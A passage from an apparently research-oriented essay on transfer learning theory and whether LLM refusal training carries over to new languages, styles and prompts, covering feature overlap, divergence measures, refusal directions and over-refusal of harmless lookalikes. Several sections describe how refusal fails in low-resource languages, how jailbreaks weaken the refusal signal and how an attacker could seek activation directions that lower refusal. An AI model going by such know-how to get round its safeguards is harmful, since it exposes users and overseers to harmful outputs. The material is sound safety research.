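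$$R = (1-\gamma)\big[1 - \cos^2\theta\,(2q - q^2)\big], \qquad q = \frac{\chi\gamma}{1+\chi\gamma}$$

where χ is the strength of the amplification. This is never higher than the scratch error of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.5, an angle of 60° and χ = 2, it is about 0.41. Training from scratch gives 0.5, and the single frozen feature of Tahir and colleagues gives 0.75. All three figures concern the same two tasks, so neither the angle nor any distance between the tasks can explain the difference between them. It depends on how much pretraining discarded. Lauditi and colleagues also found that limited source data can make transfer harmful again, as the network then amplifies a direction it has learned inaccurately.

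### The separation theorem

A distance between the inputs alone would be zero for every pair of tasks in this model, so Tahir and colleagues compare the joint distributions of inputs and labels. Their theorem states that for any source function *f* in a feature space Φ and any number δ, however large, Φ contains another function *g* for which the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is at least δ. Both functions are weighted sums of the same features, so retraining the last layer of a network with those features can change its output from one function to the other.

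The proof for KL is short. For a given input, the source label is normally distributed around *f*(*x*) and the target label around *g*(*x*), both with standard deviation σ. The log of the ratio of their densities at a label *y* is

$$\frac{(y-g(x))^2 - (y-f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

KL averages this over source labels, which have the form *y* = *f*(*x*) + ε. Substituting that into the numerator gives (*f* − *g*)² + 2ε(*f* − *g*). The noise ε averages to zero, so the second part drops out:

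$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]$$

The divergence is therefore the mean squared distance between the functions, divided by 2σ². The order of the two distributions doesn't matter here, because the noise is the same in both. If φ is any function in Φ whose mean square is 1, and *g* = *f* + *c*φ, the divergence is *c*²/(2σ²), which grows without limit as *c* increases. With σ = 0.2, a *c* of about 8.9 gives a divergence of 1,000. The paper uses a negative multiple of *f* instead. The multiple it specifies is too small when δ is large, but a larger one fixes the argument.

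The theorem includes the same claim for the Dudley metric, but there it is false. The Dudley metric is an integral probability metric, like Wasserstein-1. It is the largest gap between two distributions' average values of *h*, over all test functions *h* whose Lipschitz constant (how fast *h* can change) and largest absolute value add up to at most 1. Every such function lies between −1 and 1, so the Dudley distance between two distributions can never exceed 2, whatever their features. MMD is also at most 2 if the vectors that represent the inputs have length at most 1.

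The error comes from a lost minus sign. The proof uses cos(*y*)/2 as its test function and arrives at the average of cos *f*(*x*) − cos *g*(*x*). It then applies the inequality cos *a* + *a*² ≥ cos *b* − *b*², which is correct and can be rearranged as

$$\cos a - \cos b \;\ge\; -(a^2 + b^2)$$

The paper's next line has *f*² + *g*² without the minus sign. The metric would then grow with the square of the functions, but a difference between two cosines cannot exceed 2.

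Tahir and colleagues infer the claim for Wasserstein-1 from the one for the Dudley metric, so their argument for it fails too. The claim is still true, and can be proved using |*y*| as the test function. Wasserstein-1 restricts only how fast a test function may change, and |*y*| never changes faster than *y*. The distance is therefore at least the gap between the two tasks' average label sizes. If *g* = *c*φ, the average size of its labels is at least *c* times the average size of φ, minus the average size of the noise, so it grows without limit as *c* does. The test function *y* would not work for the linear model, because the labels in both tasks average zero.

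The theorem became less prominent between versions of the paper. In an earlier abstract, Tahir and colleagues called it a "surprising fact" that distances between datasets can fail to predict transfer. They left this out of the abstract published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025, and the theorem is now in an appendix.

### When divergence predicts transfer exactly

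The theorem shows that a large divergence is compatible with shared features. Whether divergence predicts transfer over a given set of tasks is a separate matter, and in the solvable model it often does. The mean squared distance between the two linear functions is 2 − 2cos θ, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1-\cos\theta}{\sigma^2}$$

Solving for cos θ and substituting it into the fine-tuning formula gives, for γ up to 1,

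$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{fine-tuning}} = (1-\gamma)\,\big(1 - 2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

With σ and γ fixed, the benefit of fine-tuning falls linearly as the divergence rises, crossing zero at a divergence of 1/(2σ²), which is the 12.5 in the table. Because both vectors have length 1, the angle and the divergence determine each other, so you can calculate the transferability from the divergence without examining any features. But the divergence includes the target labels, so you can't make this prediction from unlabelled data.

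Divergence becomes misleading when the target function can vary in size. Suppose the target weights are 5β<sub>s</sub>, so that every noise-free answer is five times the source answer. With σ = 0.2, the KL divergence is 200, four times that of the reversed task at 180°. The Wasserstein-1 distance is at least 3.2, whereas for functions of length 1 it can never exceed about 1.6. But the features fit perfectly. At γ = 0.5, training from scratch has an error of 12.54, and retraining the last layer on frozen features brings it close to zero. Fine-tuning helps as well. For a network with a single layer of weights, the earlier calculation extends to targets of any length:

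$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{fine-tuning}} = (1-\gamma)\,\big(\|\beta_t\|^2 - 2\sigma^2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

The formula gives +4.5 for the enlarged target and −1.5 for the reversed one, although the enlarged target is much further away. It also implies that fine-tuning helps whenever the distance between the two functions is smaller than the size of the target function, so distance measured relative to that size would correctly predict whether fine-tuning helps. As in the pooled regression of Yang and colleagues, the gap between the true weight vectors is a useful predictor when measured on the right scale.

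With frozen features, divergence can fail to predict the error even when both functions have length 1. The error, sin²θ, rises with the divergence until the angle θ reaches 90°, where KL is 25 for σ = 0.2. The error then falls to zero at 180°, while KL keeps rising to 50. Distance therefore ranks the tasks correctly as long as no angle exceeds 90°. Beyond that, the target uses the source feature with its sign reversed. A retrained last layer can easily undo the reversal, but the squared distance keeps growing and is largest at 180°.

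Tasks can also have a small KL divergence when their features do not overlap at all. If the noise variance σ² is 10, tasks at right angles have a divergence of only 0.1, because the noise almost hides the difference between them. Frozen features still do worse than training from scratch once there are more than 11 target examples per dimension.

Tahir and colleagues also simulated source and target distributions from the linear model and plotted transferability against KL divergence, calculated exactly, and Wasserstein-1 distance, estimated from samples. According to an earlier version of the paper, neither distance was negatively correlated with transferability. Both functions had length 1, so the simulation did not include the theorem's arbitrarily large distances. The caption does not give the transfer method or the range of angles, but the earlier version cites the plot when discussing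 frozen features. For fine-tuning at one noise level and one dataset size, the formula above would have produced a perfect negative correlation with KL. The plot must therefore include reversed features at angles above 90°, or combine results for different amounts of data or noise.

### Networks that are not linear

Tahir and colleagues also tested ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero when their weighted input is negative, to see whether the results extend beyond linear networks. A fixed "teacher" network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units supplied noiseless target labels, and the network they trained had 1,000 hidden units. They created the source task by removing a fraction μ of the teacher's units at random. The source has every feature the target needs at μ = 0 and a tenth of them at μ = 0.9.

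After pretraining, the trained network's features matched those of the reduced teacher almost exactly, much as the linear network had kept only β<sub>s</sub>. Tahir and colleagues then calculated how much of the target function lay outside the space of these features. This part corresponds to sin²θ, and it grew steadily with μ. The error of training from scratch fell approximately as *n*<sup>−1.18</sup>, a curve they fitted to the results because they had no theory for it. They predicted that frozen features stop helping where the two errors are equal. This prediction agreed with the measured boundary, and more closely as the number of target examples grew.

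The experiment is good evidence that missing features limit transfer in a nonlinear network, but it does not test whether feature overlap predicts transfer better than distance does, because removing units also moves the source function away from the target. Averaged over the random choice of units, the mean squared distance between the two functions is proportional to μ/(1 − μ), so it is 81 times as large at μ = 0.9 as at μ = 0.1. Ranking the source tasks by the distance between the functions would therefore give the same order, on average, as ranking them by overlap.

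Another simulation by Tahir and colleagues supports the point Lauditi and colleagues make about discarded directions. When the source task lacked 90% of the teacher's units, ordinary pretraining transferred poorly at nearly all dataset sizes. Tahir and colleagues then penalized the network during pretraining for moving its weights away from their random starting values, which preserves more varied features. The best of these networks avoided negative transfer, but Tahir and colleagues picked it by its error on the target task, so a developer without target labels could not make the same choice.

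Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, studied a network with one hidden layer, in which a coupling strength sets how closely the first-layer weights must stay to those of the source network. Zero coupling is the same as training from scratch, and infinite coupling freezes the weights. Their artificial tasks had 800 source and 200 target examples. When the target replaced a tenth of the source features with new ones, the error fell steadily as the coupling increased, so freezing was best. When it replaced half of them, freezing was no better than training from scratch, even though the other half were still relevant, and only an intermediate coupling did slightly better.

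In Ingrosso and colleagues' theory, the benefit of transfer depends on a "source-target kernel", a measure of relatedness calculated from the overlap between the source and target inputs as the network's hidden layer represents them. It therefore depends on the data as well as the learned weights. They also found that the benefit disappears in extremely wide networks whose weights hardly move in training. Such networks learn no features from the source task that they could transfer, however similar the tasks are. In a test on images of handwritten characters, the gain from transfer fell to less than 2% when the hidden layer was about ten times as wide as the number of source examples.

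Shared features can also be too weak to help. In *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) analysed small convolutional networks on two tasks. Each task has its own signal as well as one shared with the other task, and a new network for one task inherits some of the weights of a network trained on the other. If the shared signal is very weak, the inherited weights are large but contribute little to that signal, and they amplify noise in the new task. The new network then does worse than one trained from scratch. A larger or cleaner source dataset does not prevent this, because the source network learns its own task well in either case.

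Pretraining on related tasks and learning rich features may not be enough for good transfer in larger models. *When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) tests networks that learn to solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as heat flow. In one comparison, pretraining on related equations gave an error of 0.186 on a new equation, about twice the 0.094 of a network trained from scratch. The paper attributes this result more to where pretraining leaves the weights than to the choice of source equations or the richness of the features, because some starting weights are easier to adapt with further training. The deep linear model shows a simple version of this effect at 180°, where one pretrained network gives the best result in the table if only its last layer is retrained and the worst if all its layers are.

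## From the theorem to refusal: what has to change

The theorem of Tahir and colleagues concerns a network that learns one task and then retrains on labelled examples of another. A chat model that receives harmful requests in a new language or style is in a different position:

| | The theorem and its linear model | Refusal on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same distribution in both tasks | New languages, wordings or formats |
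| Correct answers | Change from source to target | Follow one intended rule throughout |
| Target examples | Labelled, and available for retraining | None |
| Success | Lower error than a network trained from scratch | The model refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones |

The most important difference is the lack of target examples. In the theorem's setting, distant tasks can transfer well because the last layer is retrained on target examples, but a safety-trained model has to handle its first Tajik prompt with the weights it already has. In the linear model, the error without retraining is the mean squared gap between the source and target functions. This equals 2σ² times the KL divergence, so at a fixed noise level KL divergence determines the zero-shot error exactly. When the target weights are five times the source weights, this error is 16, although retraining the last layer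 would remove almost all of it.

Refusal, however, is a yes-or-no decision. If the network only has to match the sign of the target, it makes no mistakes on the enlarged task, even without retraining, because multiplying by five never changes a sign. It gets every sign wrong on the reversed task and a third of them wrong at 60°, because the share of mistakes is the angle divided by 180°, whatever the length of the target weights. So even in this one model, whether distance or angle is the better predictor depends on whether one retrains the network and how one scores it.

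The theorem also leaves out changes in the inputs. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, studied a case closer to refusal, in which the inputs shift, the rule stays the same and the model sees no target examples. Their model predicts a number from a weighted sum of fixed features φ<sub>i</sub>, scaled so that on the source they are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1. An overlap matrix contains the same averages for the target:

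$$O_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[\varphi_i(x)\,\varphi_j(x)\big]$$

Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the part of the rule's weight on feature *i* that the model has not yet learned. With noise-free labels, the main part of the target error is *v*<sup>T</sup>*Ov*, and the rest comes from chance variation between training sets. The damage from a shift therefore depends on whether it enlarges features that the model has yet to learn. For example, if *v* is (0.1, 0.5), the main part of the error is 0.26 without a shift. A shift that doubles the mean square of the first feature raises it to 0.27, while one that doubles the mean square of the second raises it to 0.51.

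Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, reweighting the test images to make the predicted error as low or as high as possible. Some reweightings gave a lower error than the original distribution, and the errors of trained networks closely matched the predictions. Calculating *O* requires only unlabelled target inputs, an advantage over λ in Ben-David's bound. But the source labels have to determine the rule, and in the earlier Spanish example, English prompts alone did not.

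### One training step on fixed features

A simpler argument gives a prediction for refusal itself. Suppose a model refuses whenever a score *s*(*x*) = *w*·*h*(*x*) exceeds a threshold. The features *h*(*x*) are fixed, and training changes only the weights *w*, which start at zero. The developer trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, with a target score *y* of +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless ones.

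With the loss ½(*s* − *y*)², the gradient for one prompt at the start is −*y h*(*x*). A step of size η moves the weights against the average gradient. If μ<sub>H</sub> and μ<sub>N</sub> are the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, the change is

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\,(\mu_H - \mu_N) = \frac{\eta}{2}\,r$$

The weights therefore move along *r*, the harmful-minus-harmless difference that defines the refusal direction. Let *r*′ be the same difference for the target prompts. The step widens the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts by (η/2) *r*·*r* on the source and by (η/2) *r*·*r*′ on the target. Dividing the second by the first gives

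$$\frac{\text{gain on target}}{\text{gain on source}} = \frac{r\cdot r'}{r\cdot r} = \cos\phi\;\frac{\|r'\|}{\|r\|}$$

where φ is the angle between the two differences. This ratio is the retained component, so in this model the retained component is the share of the source gain that carries over to the target. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* applies the same formula to finished models. For Swahili in a Llama model, it reports a cosine of 0.46 but a retained component of only 27%, because the Swahili difference is about 0.59 times as long as the English one.

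The ratio depends on which distribution is the source and which is the target, unlike a symmetric distance. If *r* is (4, 3) and *r*′ is (2, 1.5), half of the gain from training on the source carries over to the target. Training on the target instead would widen the gap on the source twice as much as on the target. The calculation requires knowing which target prompts are harmful, but not how the model replies to them. Translated prompts can take their labels from the originals.

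### Training every layer

Safety training usually changes weights in many layers. The gradient ∇*s*(*x*) lists how fast the score on prompt *x* changes with each of those weights. A small training step on *x* changes the score on another prompt *x*′ by approximately

$$\Delta s(x') \approx -\eta\,\ell'(x)\;\nabla s(x')\cdot\nabla s(x)$$

where ℓ′(*x*) is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, which is negative if the score is too low. The product of the two gradients is the neural tangent kernel. If it is positive, a step that raises refusal on one prompt also raises it on the other. A product of zero means the step has no effect on the other prompt, to this level of approximation, and a negative one means that refusal falls there.

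When only the last layer trains, ∇*s*(*x*) is *h*(*x*), and the formula reduces to the earlier one. When all layers train, *G* replaces *r*, where *G* is the average gradient on harmful prompts minus the average gradient on harmless ones. The predicted share of the source gain becomes *G*·*G*′/(*G*·*G*). Feature overlap then means that *G* for the source and *G*′ for the target point in similar directions.

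Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used a version of this expansion to study how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied it to refusal, focusing on the first token of the reply. They trained three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that resembled them, such as "How to kill a python process".

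They calculated the size of the kernel between pairs of prompts, using 25 harmful prompts, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary ones. The kernel was particularly large between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes, and its size stayed fairly stable during training. This fits the explanation that refusal spreads between prompts that depend on the same weights. However, their measure is never negative, so it shows how strongly training on one prompt affects another but not whether refusal rises or falls.

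Lu and colleagues then deliberately changed the kernel by adding a stage before safety training. This stage pushed the activations of harmful prompts and lookalikes apart at a middle layer, with all later layers frozen. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a weighted product of these activations limits the size of the kernel, so reducing the product should shrink the kernel. When they measured the kernel between the two groups, it had shrunk.

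With the extra stage, Qwen2.5-7B answered 71% of harmless prompts in OR-Bench, a separate set of lookalikes, compared with 34% under ordinary safety training. It responded safely to 94% of harmful prompts, compared with 95% under ordinary training. When the ordinary training data also included lookalikes with helpful answers, the model answered only 53% of the harmless prompts.

This experiment is better evidence than a correlation. The test prompts and the 1,000 refusal examples were the same with and without the extra stage, so no distance between their texts can explain the improvement. But a distance between activations might explain it, because the extra stage also pushed the activations apart.

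### Where the approximation breaks

The expansion describes small changes to a model. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions under which it remains accurate throughout training. The output must change almost linearly with the weights, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training. In tests on 14 language tasks, these conditions often held when the researchers phrased the task as filling in a missing word. The kernel approximation did not work well when they added a new output layer instead. Refusal training resembles the missing-word version because it adjusts the probabilities of words the model can already produce, but the experiments did not cover chat models.

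*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) derives a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can drift from its linear approximation. The limit grows with training time and with the model's initial error. Penalising movement of the weights away from their starting values keeps the model closer to the approximation, but too strong a penalty makes the fine-tuned model worse. The approximation is therefore least trustworthy for a base model that answers nearly every harmful request and needs long training to stop doing so.

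The optimizer also matters. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight. Malladi and colleagues showed that early in training Adam behaves much like a method that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The kernel then becomes ∇*s*(*x*′)·sign(∇*s*(*x*)). Suppose the gradient on a training prompt is (4, 0.1). An ordinary gradient step changes the score of a prompt with gradient (1, 0) forty times as much as that of a prompt with gradient (0, 1), while a sign step changes both equally. Measuring overlap with ordinary gradients could therefore rank these two prompts wrongly even for the first step.

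Longer training can change the prediction even if the features stay fixed and the score remains linear. If training reaches the best least-squares fit, the weights point along Σ⁻¹*r* rather than *r*, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix of the activations. This gives more weight to directions in which prompts of the same class vary little. Suppose *r* is (4, 3) and *r*′ is (4, 0), with variances of 16 along the first direction and 1 along the second. The first step carries over 64% of the source gain, but the final fit carries over only 10%.

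The derivation also assumes that harmful and harmless prompts start with errors of the same size. If the model instead starts with a constant score of −1, so that it answers everything, the harmless prompts have no error and the first step follows μ<sub>H</sub>, the average harmful activation, instead of *r*. This average includes whatever harmful prompts share with prompts in general, so refusal scores can rise on all prompts. Something similar may have occurred in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, where the probability that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused ordinary prompts reached about 10% early in training.

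The kernel can also change during training, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) points out. It cites evidence from Ren and Sutherland for a weaker assumption, that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during language-model fine-tuning. That would be enough to rank targets, but not to predict the exact share of the gain.

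### The same distance in different directions

For refusal, as for linear regression, the direction of a shift can matter more than its size. Suppose activations on harmful prompts are normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction, centred 2 units on the refusing side of the threshold. The model then refuses 97.7% of these prompts. If the distribution moves without changing shape, its KL divergence from the original is half the squared length of the move, and its Wasserstein-1 distance from the original is the length itself.

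| Shift in harmful prompts | Wasserstein-1 | KL divergence | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| 10 units at right angles to the refusal direction | 10 | 50 | 97.7% |
| 2 units against the refusal direction | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 units along the refusal direction | 2 | 2 | Almost 100% |

These distances compare learned activations instead of raw text, but that does not solve the problem, because only movement along the refusal direction affects the decision. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of 10 units typically has a component of only about 0.16 along any one direction. If that component went against refusal, the refusal rate would fall to 96.7%. Real shifts are not random, however, and an attacker can look for a direction that affects refusal.

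Distance still limits how far the refusal rate can fall. In this example, a KL divergence of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of 1 unit, so the rate cannot fall below 84.1%. At a divergence of 50, the lowest possible rate is practically zero. Like Ben-David's bound, this limit can be reassuring only when the distance is small, because a large distance allows almost any outcome.

The example also shows why the choice of overlap measure matters. Suppose harmless prompts are centred 2 units on the answering side, so that *r* has length 4. If only the harmful prompts move 10 units at right angles to *r*, the cosine between *r* and *r*′ falls to 0.37, because *r*′ has grown in a direction that doesn't affect the decision. The retained component stays at 100%, and the model refuses as often as before.

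The retained component can also be misleading. If harmful and harmless prompts both move 2 units against the refusal direction, the gap between them does not change and the retained component is still 100%, but refusal of harmful prompts drops to 50%. The classes are still as easy to separate, but the model's threshold is now in the wrong place. Predicting the refusal rate therefore also requires the position of the target prompts relative to the threshold. Such a shift could be one reason why Aziz and colleagues found that refusal fell in low-resource languages while harmful and harmless prompts remained separable.

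### Predictions that separate the two views

Many ordinary comparisons cannot distinguish the two views. Prompts in a scarce language may be both distant from the English training data and low in overlap, so both views predict weak refusal. They disagree in two cells of this table:

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Large distance** | Distance predicts failure; overlap predicts refusal | Both predict failure |
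| **Small distance** | Both predict refusal | Distance predicts refusal; overlap predicts failure |

A translation into a well-resourced language could fall in the upper left cell, since it shares few words with the English prompt but may produce similar activations along the refusal direction. The lower right cell requires a small edit that moves the activations against the refusal direction. One candidate is to keep almost all of a request's wording but ask for a one-letter answer. A researcher would have to measure both distance and overlap in each case, because a translation or a small edit might not fall in the expected cell.

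The overlap view also predicts how large the target gain should be. If the one-step model is right, a plot of the target gain, as a share of the source gain, against the retained component should lie close to a line with a slope of 1. Once overlap and the threshold are known, distance should add nothing to the prediction. If distance still improves the prediction, either the measured directions miss something relevant to refusal or the overlap view is wrong.

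The derivation uses activations from before safety training. If overlap is measured in a finished chat model instead, a small *r*′ could be a result of refusal failing to carry over rather than the cause. A good test would measure overlap before safety training, predict the gain on each target, and then train. Comparing styles within one language would also hold the amount of pretraining data in that language constant.

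### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The overlap has to be in directions that affect the decision to refuse. Two languages might share 999 of 1,000 feature directions, including those for topics and grammar, but not the one that triggers refusal. The retained component could then be zero despite 99.9% overlap. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Bridges Safety?* that disabling the safety-related pathways that other languages share with English raised attack success far more than disabling the same number of random pathways.

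A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may not be the one that triggers refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. It compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt, which comes after the chat template's formatting marks. Activations at the end of the instruction clustered mainly by whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt clustered mainly by whether the model refused.

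Zhao and colleagues then tested what each direction does. To harmless instructions, they appended a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction makes the model refuse ordinary harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, since a single direction for both would have changed the answer in both cases. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal largely intact.

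This can undermine a prediction. Suppose a late layer adds a harm feature, equal to 1 for harmful prompts, to a language feature, equal to 1 for English ones, and triggers refusal if the total exceeds 1.5. The harm feature is identical in Spanish, so its retained component is 100%, but the model refuses harmful prompts only in English.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. A classifier could identify a prompt's language from the activations with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18 (chance was 17%). The middle layers, where the model detects harm, therefore contain much less information about the language. The change in activations that accompanies refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction at every layer (cosine at most 0.10), and its length grew about 37-fold between layers 4 and 18. Harm detection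 can thus be similar across languages while refusal is uneven, so overlap measured in the middle layers could be high even for languages in which the model seldom refuses.

The harm direction's influence on refusal seems to vary. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, adding it to harmless prompts made Llama and Qwen models refuse. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the effect of adding it once at layer 10 disappeared before the output. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the harm and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. If models fail to refuse new kinds of harmful prompt because this link fails, strengthening it should help more than improving harm detection.

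Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of the open model OLMo, found that different types of harm occupy a shared but structured space. A single average difference can then hide a failure on one type behind success on the others. The study also warns that a direction may separate harmful from harmless prompts in familiar data by superficial cues in their wording. Such a direction could overlap heavily with a close paraphrase of a request but only slightly with the same request in another style, even if the model represents both as harmful.

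## Measuring overlap and divergence in a language model

To test these predictions, a researcher has to compute overlap and distance from actual prompts. For most measures, the researcher first runs each prompt through the model and records one layer's activation at one token position, often the last. This gives a table with one row per prompt and one column per activation dimension. The measures differ in what else they need.

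| Measure | Needed besides the source and target prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature overlap rate | Nothing | 0 to 1 |
| Cosine between refusal directions | Harmful or harmless labels for both sets | −1 to 1 |
| Silhouette score | Labels for one set at a time | −1 to 1 |
| Probe transfer | Labels for both sets | Accuracy or AUC, 0 to 1 |
| Centred kernel alignment | One-to-one pairs of prompts | 0 to 1, or −1 to 1 if debiased |
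| Gradient similarity | Labels for both sets, and a gradient for each prompt | −1 to 1 |
| KL, MMD and Wasserstein | Nothing | 0 upwards |

### Subspaces and directions

The feature overlap rate comes from Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*. It is the average share of a target activation's squared length that lies in the subspace *F* of the source activations:

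$$\mathrm{FOR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}\left[\frac{\|\mathrm{Proj}_F\, h(x)\|^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}\right]$$

To find *F*, Gao uses principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the source activations vary along them, and keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the variance. If this leaves only the direction (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier toy model, the activation (5, 0) has a projection of 4, so its share is 16/25, or 0.64. The share for (−3, 4) is 0, so the average is 0.32.

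The cut-off matters because every extra component raises the overlap of any target. If *F* has *k* of *d* dimensions, random directions overlap with it by *k*/*d* on average. With 300 of the 768 dimensions in the smaller version of BERT, that is 0.39. A large component common to all activations also pushes the overlap towards 1 unless the researcher subtracts it first. The calculation uses no labels, so the cut-off could discard the direction that triggers refusal.

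The cosine between refusal directions avoids this last problem, but it depends on the layer. Aziz and colleagues removed the direction at each layer in turn and kept the layer where refusal in high-resource languages fell most. This was layer 15 in Qwen2.5-7B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. They made this choice without using the low-resource languages they later studied. Choosing the layer where the cosine best matches refusal on the target would be circular, because the cosine is meant to predict that refusal.

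Small samples lower the cosine. Suppose activations have 4,096 independent dimensions, each with variance 1, and the true harmful-minus-harmless difference has length 8. With 128 prompts of each kind, sampling error adds a random vector that also has length of about 8. Two independent estimates of the same direction therefore have a cosine of only about 0.5, and the retained component is too low by the same factor. Translations of the same prompts share some of this error, which can raise the cosine. Comparing estimates from two halves of the English prompts shows how high the cosine can be at that sample size.

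A lower cosine need not mean worse separation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested classifiers trained on the activations of base models from four families. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in later versions of those models, although the direction that distinguishes the two had rotated by up to 35° (a cosine of 0.82).

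### Separation and probes

The silhouette score measures how well two groups separate. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to prompts with the same label and *b* its average distance to those with the other label. The score is the average over all prompts of

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score is calculated on one set of prompts at a time, so two languages can both score well even if their refusal directions are at right angles. Wang and colleagues also found that Yoruba, where refusal often failed, sometimes scored higher than better-protected German, because the harmful Yoruba prompts formed a compact cluster.

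The number of dimensions also has a large effect on the silhouette score. If two classes are 4 units apart along one direction and have variance 1 in each dimension, a threshold halfway between them classifies 97.7% of prompts correctly. The silhouette score is about 0.7 when that is the only dimension. It falls to about 0.001 with 4,096 dimensions, because differences irrelevant to the label then make up nearly all of the distance between any two prompts.

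A researcher can look for the useful direction directly by fitting a linear classifier, called a probe, to labelled source activations and applying it unchanged to the target. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the classifier's threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Aziz and colleagues obtained AUCs above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than half of harmful prompts. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language often improved classification by correcting the threshold.

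The choice of test data matters at least as much. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports probes that exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data but lost 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper attributes the drop to superficial patterns in the prompts. A misplaced threshold could also cause some of the drop, particularly on a dataset with only one kind of prompt. Measuring AUC on a mixed dataset would separate the two explanations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found evidence of both problems. Thresholds set on one dataset did not suit another, and on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful.

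### Paired prompts and gradients

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations for matching inputs, such as requests and their translations. In each set, the researcher subtracts the average activation and calculates the dot product between every pair of prompts. This gives two square tables, *K* and *L*, and CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

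With few prompts and many dimensions, this number is close to 1 even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation of its value for random tables, which is 0.97 for 128 prompts and 4,096 dimensions on each side. A debiased version leaves out each prompt's product with itself. In their tests, it stayed near zero for random data and for real data with the rows shuffled. For this reason, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses the debiased version for language models.

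Debiased CKA can still be too low if the researcher records only some of the units. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that the error grows with the number of dimensions in which the activations actually vary. By their formula, two perfectly aligned sets of activations with 300 such dimensions score about 0.40 if the researcher samples 200 units from each. This error matters most for brain recordings, because a researcher can read every activation in an open language model.

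A more basic flaw of CKA for studying refusal is that rotating all the activations leaves it unchanged. If the Spanish activations in the toy model were the English ones rotated by 90°, CKA would be 1. But the harmful-minus-harmless difference would change from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), which is at a right angle to the direction on which refusal depends. Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two networks, but not within one network, because its later layers depend on fixed directions.

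Gradient similarity relates most directly to training. It is the cosine between *G* and *G*′, where *G* is the average gradient of a refusal score on the source's harmful prompts minus the average on its harmless prompts, and *G*′ is the same difference for the target. The refusal score must be numerical, such as the log-odds that the first token opens a refusal. Each gradient of a model with 7 billion weights contains 7 billion numbers, but projecting the gradients onto a few thousand random directions roughly preserves their dot products. A few prompts with very large gradients can dominate the averages.

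### Estimating distances from samples

To compute KL divergence, a researcher has to estimate probabilities. With word frequencies, this is difficult for words that never occur in the source. If such a word makes up 1% of the target text, it contributes 0.09 to the KL divergence from the source if the researcher assigns it a source probability of one in a million, and 0.16 for one in a billion. For activations, a researcher can fit a normal distribution to each set. In 4,096 dimensions, each distribution's covariance matrix has 8.4 million separate entries, and with fewer prompts than dimensions, the fitted KL divergence is not finite.

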